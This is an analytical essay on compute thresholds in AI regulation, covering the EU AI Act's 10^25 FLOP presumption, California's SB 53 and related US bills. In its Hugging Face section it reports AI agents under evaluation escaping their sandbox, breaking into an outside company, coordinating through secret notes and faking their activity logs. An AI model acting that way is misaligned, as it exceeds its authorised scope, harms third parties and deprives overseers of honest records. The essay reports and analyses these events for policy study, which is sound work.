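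The old computer limits suggest that it will be difficult to check who uses exported chips and how. Licences in the 1990s often specified where a computer had to stay and what its owner could use it for, and US officials were supposed to check. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that the Chinese government decided when those checks took place, and more than 700 were outstanding. Data centres in other countries may be easier to inspect. But a Chinese company can rent computing power there through a foreign subsidiary, which some had already used to buy chips, so a seller has to find out who owns the data centre's customers as well as what the chip can do.

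## The European Union's 10^25 presumption

An exporter can tell from a datasheet whether the 2023 chip rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses its numerical threshold for AI models only to create a presumption. The Act's strictest rules on AI models have a function-based test, which is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer may argue against the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may apply the same rules to a model trained with less compute.

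### From training plan to classification

A company planning to sell a large language model in Europe first has to work out whether it is a "general-purpose AI model". Article 3 of the Act defines this as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range.

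The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a compute threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, images or video, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model*. A weather-forecasting model trained with the same compute would not count, because it does only one thing. The guidelines are not binding, though the law firm Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). The threshold is low, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, put at least 324 models above it in May 2025.

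Every company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, known as the model's provider, must document the training, including the compute used. Providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

The European Commission's *Article 51* provides two routes into this heavier tier. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 3, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify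 by the first route.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company then has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of it becoming known that it will. According to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the reason is that developers allocate compute before training starts, so they can tell in advance that a model will reach the threshold.

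*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares six moments at which a developer could be said to know that its model will cross the threshold. When a company plans its data centre, up to a year ahead, its estimate of training compute is very uncertain. When training ends, the figure is exact, but the regulator can no longer prevent anything. The study favours the point at which the company commits its chips to the main training run, usually a few days to two weeks before the run begins.

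With its notification, the company may argue under Article 52 that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This is a demanding standard because the company must disprove a risk, which is harder than testing for the capability that Article 51 presumes. A company that notifies before training also has no model to test and can only compare its plans with existing models. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the more heavily regulated tier.

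A company that stays below 10^25 may still have to notify the Commission, because the duty covers any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute it used. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* sets out the criteria. Some are mechanism-based, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns), the size or quality of the training data, and training compute. Others concern what the model can do and how many people use it, including benchmark results and the number of registered users. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A designated company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the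 decision.

The designation power weakens the incentive to stay just under the threshold. Nvidia could sell the A800 freely because the chip fell below a limit and was therefore outside the export rule. An AI developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations would avoid the presumption, but would still owe the same duties if its model were as capable as the best available.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold, which the preamble calls "initial." Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act when technical progress makes that necessary. A delegated act is legislation that the Commission writes under powers granted by an earlier law, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. American presidents raised the computer export limits under a similar power, but here the elected parliament can block a change.

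### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that it achieves in practice. It is usually 20 to 60 percent, according to Erben and colleagues. Chips often sit idle until data arrives from memory or other calculations finish.

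Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppose a company uses the same number of chips for 80 days at 35 percent utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 80 days is 6.9 million seconds.

16,384 × 6,912,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25

The result is four times the threshold. The run would cross 10^25 after about twenty days, but the company could have done this calculation before the run began.

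The other method estimates the number of operations from the model's design. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters afterwards.

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate includes only the active ones.

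The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with both figures available. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean.

Unlike the export rules' measure of processing performance, a FLOP count does not depend on the length of the numbers. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although a chip can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, and they estimate that this could reduce its total almost fortyfold. If developers ever trained leading models this way, the threshold would miss them, even though no one intended that.

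### Which computation counts as training

Adding up the compute used to train a model is simpler than deciding which compute to include. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. *Recital 111*, the part of the preamble on this threshold, extends the total to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model.

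Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

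On the same principle, they exclude abandoned experiments and any synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They acknowledge that excluding this synthetic data conflicts with the preamble. A company that followed their advice might therefore report less compute than the Commission expects.

If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one system that chooses between them, its training compute could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, because they think combining models adds little new ability. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, though they know of no sign that anyone does.

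According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat all later training by the original developer as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A company therefore cannot train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, release it, add another 3 × 10^24 and treat the result as a new model whose compute count starts from zero. Like performance density for chips, the rule stops a company from escaping a limit by dividing one thing into parts.

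Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the modifier does not know the original total, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives substitute thresholds of a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

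| Training compute | Consequence | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23, in a model that generates text, images or video | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose | Guidelines, not binding |
| More than 10^25 | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the Commission | Articles 51 and 52 |
| More than a third of the original, spent on a modification | The company that modified the model becomes a provider, with duties limited to the modification | Guidelines, not binding |

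For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25, so the modification alone would have to exceed the systemic-risk threshold to cross the line. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of Meta's own fine-tuning stages used about 1 percent of the original compute. The line protects small firms that adapt a model to, say, answer customers' questions, but it may also exempt modifications that matter. DeepSeek used about a fifth of R1's total compute on the extra training that improved its reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used to train the underlying model, so another company doing the same work would have stayed below the line.

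### Checking a developer's figure

Erben and colleagues consider developers who might cheat by understating the size of a training run or by not reporting it at all.

The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, can check for understated compute by asking for both estimates and comparing them with each other and with the electricity used in training, which developers must document. These checks need no new powers, but they are weak against fraud because the developer supplies all the figures. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the study treats them as evidence of non-compliance only when they differ by more than a factor of ten. A company that had used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report half of that, which is below the threshold, and stay within the margin of error.

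Cloud companies could supply independent evidence because they record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. The AI Act does not clearly require them to share those records, and about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. This evidence is also less useful when the cloud company and the AI developer belong to the same group.

Finding an unreported training run is harder. Regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must, or use company announcements and satellite images to map large computing sites. They could also estimate compute from a model's performance. Epoch AI tested that method on models whose compute is known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. Regulators could therefore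 treat such estimates as grounds for suspicion, but not as proof of a violation.

Employees may be the best source of information about a training run. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations of it, and an engineer who worked on a run knows roughly how long it lasted and how many chips it used. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would be more reliable, but Erben and colleagues note that it does not exist yet. They conclude that thorough verification is unlikely without new laws or international agreements.

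These weaknesses matter less for the largest developers. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it involves many employees, suppliers and investors, and a company that advertises its model as one of the best in the world can hardly claim that it used little compute. The doubtful cases are companies near the threshold, and for them the Commission's power to designate models matters more than an exact count.

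### A fixed number and a moving standard

High-impact capabilities are defined by the most advanced models at the time, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. The threshold matched the definition reasonably well when legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the best models, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By February 2025 xAI had released Grok-3, trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times as much. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 still falls under the presumption, though it would probably be well behind the leading models.

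By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers, and could not rule out another 22. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, because most developers do not publish the necessary details. The total has certainly grown since. Epoch AI's median projection was about thirty models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Adding the earlier models between 10^25 and 10^26 would bring the total above the EU threshold to more than fifty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

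Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think compute is most useful for identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models, a number that a regulator has the staff to examine, and that 10^25 already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold annually, so the threshold would have to double every six months to keep covering about the same number of models.

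The argument for lowering the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, would therefore need a lower number each year. A regulator that wants to study the newest models would instead raise the threshold. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to this second aim, because it compares models with each other and not with a fixed level of danger. A model that could help someone make a weapon would therefore no longer meet the definition once enough better models existed, even if it had become no safer.

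Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can designate any dangerous model below the threshold. This is a good legal reply, but it assumes the Commission will notice the model. They also acknowledge that compute is a weaker guide when a developer improves an old model with little extra compute, and that the threshold leaves out the inference compute customers use after release.

### What has changed since the rules took effect

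The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The threshold is still 10^25. The Commission is not publicly known to have designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal from a company above it, although an accepted rebuttal could easily remain unknown because companies make their arguments in confidential notifications.

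In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as some medical devices and recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 and 52. It extended the AI Office's sole authority over products built on general-purpose models to cases where the model and the product come from different companies in the same group. It also removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice general legal force. A code remains a voluntary way for model providers to show that they are meeting their duties.

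On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Less than three weeks later a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. A spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

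## The 10^26 line in American law and the Hugging Face incident

In the European Union, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still come under the strictest rules, because the Commission may designate it. American lawmakers chose a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, and California, the first state to enact it, gave no official a similar power. In July 2026, about half a year after California's law took effect, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. They based this on the law's definition of a reportable incident and, as far as anyone has shown, not on the compute threshold.

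### From an interim number to a state definition

The 10^26 threshold entered American law through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mostly by function. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

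A company could hardly tell in advance whether it was building such a model. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied interim ones itself until then. Under the interim conditions, a company had to report any model it trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if it trained the model mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Because integer operations counted, a developer could not lower its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic. No known model exceeded 10^26 operations at the time.

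President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule. By then, state legislators had already put the interim number into bills, but without the function-based definition it stood in for.

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco put the 10^26 threshold into SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices. It also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the extra training exceeded a lower compute threshold and cost more than $10 million.

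The cost test would have spared universities and small companies, but it would also have removed large models from the law as computing got cheaper. If a developer uses Nvidia H100 chips at 35 percent utilisation, as in the European example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 79 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $159 million and the law covers the model, but at $1.25 it costs about $99 million and the same model is not covered.

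SB 1047 allowed its compute threshold to be updated. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the figures by regulation from 2027, and the original definition would have stayed in place if the agency did nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 figure. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by focusing "only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which is the usual complaint that mechanism-based definitions are under-inclusive.

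In between, a group of experts that Newsom had convened wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It found training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, though best used together with others. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that advice in part. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the final wording, which has three layers:

- A *foundation model* is a model that a developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks.
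- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
- A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

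Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model, covering seven items such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers, those that meet the revenue test, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only large developers face the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

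The revenue test does not become easier to meet as computing gets cheaper, but it measures the company rather than the model. A start-up that has raised two billion dollars but has no revenue yet is not a large frontier developer, whatever it trains. People who adapt somebody else's model fall outside the definition of a frontier developer unless they themselves have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the line.

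New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill copied SB 1047's two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models made by distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

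Illinois followed in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Measure | Compute line | Money test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
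| SB 1047, California | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | More than 10^26, or distillation from such a model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distillation | Signed December 2025 with agreed changes |

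### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions against its systems within hours. It had detected and stopped the attack without outside help. The following week OpenAI announced that the intruder had been its own software.

According to KQED, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only route to the Internet was through an internal service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to gain higher privileges, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with Internet access.

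The models then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. They used stolen credentials and other methods to break in and reach a production database. OpenAI had asked for hacking inside the sandbox but for nothing outside it. The company named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. News reports differ on whether two or three models took part.

Later findings made the event look larger. OpenAI was running many AI agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and about 700 joined the attack. It also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

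OpenAI set the terms of that investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

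A developer has to report an event under SB 53 only if it involves a frontier model and is a "critical safety incident". Whether a model is a frontier model depends on compute, and the law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What has to have happened | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Someone gets at, changes or removes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No injury |
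| Catastrophic harm | A frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by an unsupervised cyberattack | An unsupervised cyberattack, but far below this scale |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

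Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Snow's conclusion is plainly right for the first three kinds, which require physical injury or damage on a huge scale. It is less certain for deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and an agent that falsifies its own logs during a hacking test is doing something else. OpenAI could reply that hacking consists of defeating security controls, so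 its test was designed to elicit this behavior too.

The remaining condition, that the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", is harder to apply. The state could argue that breaking into a website for sharing models does not make 50 deaths more likely. Critics could argue that agents coordinating in secret and hiding their tracks are the best evidence of such a risk so far. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their report at the end of August, so he may not have had the evidence most relevant to this condition.

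The compute line had no apparent effect on whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Nothing OpenAI or the state has said suggests that the models fell below 10^26, although OpenAI has not published their training compute. If they had fallen below it, the company would not have had to report the incident even if someone had died, because SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the line. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" for mandatory reporting when it passed. She may have meant the compute line, the definition of an incident, or both.

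One of the models was unreleased, but that made no difference either. A developer must publish the short report on a new model only when it releases the model, but the duty to report incidents applies whether or not the model has been released. The state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use.

The gap was deliberate. The analysis of the final bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that Wiener accepted to meet opponents' concerns. One narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others removed independent audits, which were to have started in 2030, and excluded incidents and models below the compute line from the mandatory part of the law. Everybody involved in drafting the definition could therefore have worked out that a harmless escape would not count, and its failure ten months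 after enactment involved neither drift nor avoidance.

The public would not have learned much from a report anyway, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, the first by January 2027. The main benefit would have been that officials heard about the escape from OpenAI within 15 days and could ask questions, whereas without a report OpenAI chose what to disclose and when.

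### The same event under the EU AI Act

OpenAI's position in Europe was different, because the presumption at 10^25 almost certainly covers its leading models. A provider of a model with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, but its list of harms is wider and includes serious damage to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims or dollar amount. If the agents took Europeans' personal data from Hugging Face, that might qualify, but in July it was unclear whether they had taken any customer data.

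The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, goes further. Its signatories commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights. A break-in by the provider's own agents fits that description much better than it fits any of California's four kinds of incident.

Unlike SB 53, however, the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this excluded its unreleased model. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if customers were already using it, and weaker still because the harm fell on a company outside the test.

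As officials read it, the Californian duty to report did not cover the incident. The European duty probably did, but no European authority could yet have fined OpenAI for staying silent, because the Commission's power to enforce that duty began a few weeks after the break-in. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, but did not say which ones.

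### Demands for a stronger law

Wiener's view hardened over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though unfinished. By September he had told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident and that people who had called its concerns science fiction had been wrong.

He has a reasonable case. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report, within 72 hours, events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and one of the listed events was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That describes the break-in well, and the requirement would have applied even if no one was hurt. A developer could still have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased, as it could under SB 53's deception clause. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a policy group, argues in the same article that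 the audits SB 1047 would have required could have exposed the weak controls beforehand.

OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition is function-based, and because of the word "could", it doesn't require that damage has already occurred. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet it. An agent that escaped its sandbox and deleted a public database might not, since nothing confidential would be involved.

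OpenAI also asked for stricter security throughout development. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought such rules might help OpenAI keep its lead, because competitors would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI described its new safeguards as costly and slow to build. Kimura's criticism applies mainly to the security requirements, since a duty to report break-ins costs little for a company that has not had one.

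Attorney General Rob Bonta acted without waiting for a new law. He opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack. A lawsuit can punish an escape the state knows about, but it does not help the state learn of one that a company keeps secret.

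Two days later the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Newsom had ordered in September. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report's main recommendations are that the state should widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

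The published recommendations propose no replacement for the 10^26 compute line, but they call for baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow. Read literally, that phrase would drop the compute line for the new duties. A bill could hardly apply it literally, because a two-person company that sells a recipe app built on someone else's model would then need independent safety tests. The drafters will have to decide again which developers the duties cover. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

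### Claude models below the line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is one of the companies SB 53 was meant to cover, and its models were among the most capable on sale. If he is right, the law's definition of a frontier model missed most of the models Anthropic released in the law's first year.

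Anthropic still owes duties under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the line, but the duties apply model by model. If it releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the law does not require a public report on that model, the company's published safety plan need not cover it, and an incident involving it is not reportable. A competitor whose models all stayed below the line would have no duties under the law. The whistleblower chapter is somewhat better designed, because it protects employees of a frontier developer who report dangers from any of its foundation models, whatever their compute.

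McCandlish's "most" does not identify the exceptions, so the strongest models could be above or below the line. Nor does it show how far below 10^26 the others were. The total also depends on what Anthropic counted. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not mention compute used to produce synthetic training data, or to train a stronger model whose outputs are then used for training. Two honest companies doing similar work could therefore calculate totals on opposite sides of the line.

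Nothing suggests avoidance here. Anthropic supported SB 53 and was asking for a lower threshold when McCandlish made the disclosure. Developers also had commercial reasons to build more capable models with less training compute. This is therefore a case of drift, and it happened quickly, since the law was less than a year old.

### A federal line at 10^25

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on the most advanced AI, and Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations. The main argument for that number comes from McCandlish's disclosure. A federal law that copied California's 10^26 threshold would leave out most of Anthropic's recent models, and presumably comparable models from other companies. Amodei wants legislation because of the risks of biological attacks, loss of human control and widespread job losses, none of which depends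 on whether a model used more or less than 10^26 operations.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, objected to the proposed 10^25 threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models use about 10^27 operations, so the threshold is a hundred times too low for rules that claim to be about the frontier. He argued that it would reach smaller firms and independent developers, and that the best-funded laboratories would bear the cost of compliance most easily because it is largely fixed.

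The two men picture the frontier differently. The actual compute of most Claude models is within a factor of ten of the proposed line. A hundredfold gap may be right for the largest training runs, but a line based on those runs would exclude most of the models Anthropic sold in 2026.

Sacks's concern about small firms is stronger, and it will become more so over time. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 8 million H100 hours and costs about $16 million at $2 an hour. An independent developer could not afford that, but a well-funded start-up could, and the price will keep falling. Few developers had passed 10^25 when Epoch AI counted them in 2025, but the number is growing.

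SB 53 shows how a law could meet the objection while keeping a low compute line. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish seven simple facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't. Congress could set the line at 10^25 and require testing and audits only for companies above a revenue figure. The remaining dispute would be about the law's purpose, specifically whether a small company with a dangerous model should escape the heavier duties, and no choice of number could settle it.

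### The yearly review and its limits

SB 53 was written with the expectation that its definitions would go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer so that they apply to models and developers actually at the frontier. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026.

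The department has to weigh several things. It must look at thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. It must take in views from academics, companies and others. The remaining three criteria concern how usable a definition is:

- A developer should be able to find out, before training or releasing a model, whether the law will apply.
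- Working out whether the law applies should be simple.
- People other than the developer should be able to verify the answer.

A compute line does well on the first, since a company plans its chips and training time in advance, and fairly well on the second. It does badly on verifiability. The public learned that most of a year's Claude models were below the line only when an Anthropic founder chose to mention it. A capability test is easier for outsiders to check once the model is available to them, but a developer cannot know the result before training. A revenue line does well on all three, at least for companies that publish accounts, but does not measure anything about the model. The department could recommend a combination, such as a lower compute line with a capability test as a second route to coverage, but each addition makes the answer less simple.

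Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated as threats change. The law's review is weaker than that suggests, because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July, and the department can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass a new statute to adopt them.

An earlier version of the bill was stronger on this second point. In the summer of 2025, it let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. In September, the legislature replaced that power with the yearly report.

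The constitution did not require this. A legislature that makes the basic choices in a statute may let an agency fill in the details. Federal courts ask whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a lenient test that the Supreme Court applied leniently again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, which made selling them a crime, because Congress had specified what to consider. California's courts similarly ask whether the legislature has settled the fundamental policy and given the agency adequate standards. A power to reset the compute line as the frontier advances, guided by the criteria now in the review, would very probably pass either test.

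Without such a grant, an agency can do almost nothing to change a number in a statute. A California regulation is invalid if it conflicts with the statute, and "greater than 10^26" is unambiguous. The legislature also could not safely tie California's threshold to any threshold Congress later sets, because the state's Supreme Court warned in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948) against adopting another government's future rules in advance. SB 53 avoids this problem by directing the department to align only its recommendations with federal law.

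The only relevant power that SB 53 delegates concerns reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and developers may then choose to comply with that standard instead. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a broader definition of an incident, designation could bring that definition into California, but only for developers who chose the federal standard.

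Delegation has drawbacks too. Officials kept raising the computer export limits to follow the market, and an Attorney General who could lower California's line could also raise it under pressure from the same companies that got the 2025 bill narrowed. Legislation is slower and more public. It will first be tested in January 2027, when the department's recommendations on the three definitions are due and any bill to widen incident reporting will start moving through the legislature under a new governor.

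## Why capability can rise without more training compute

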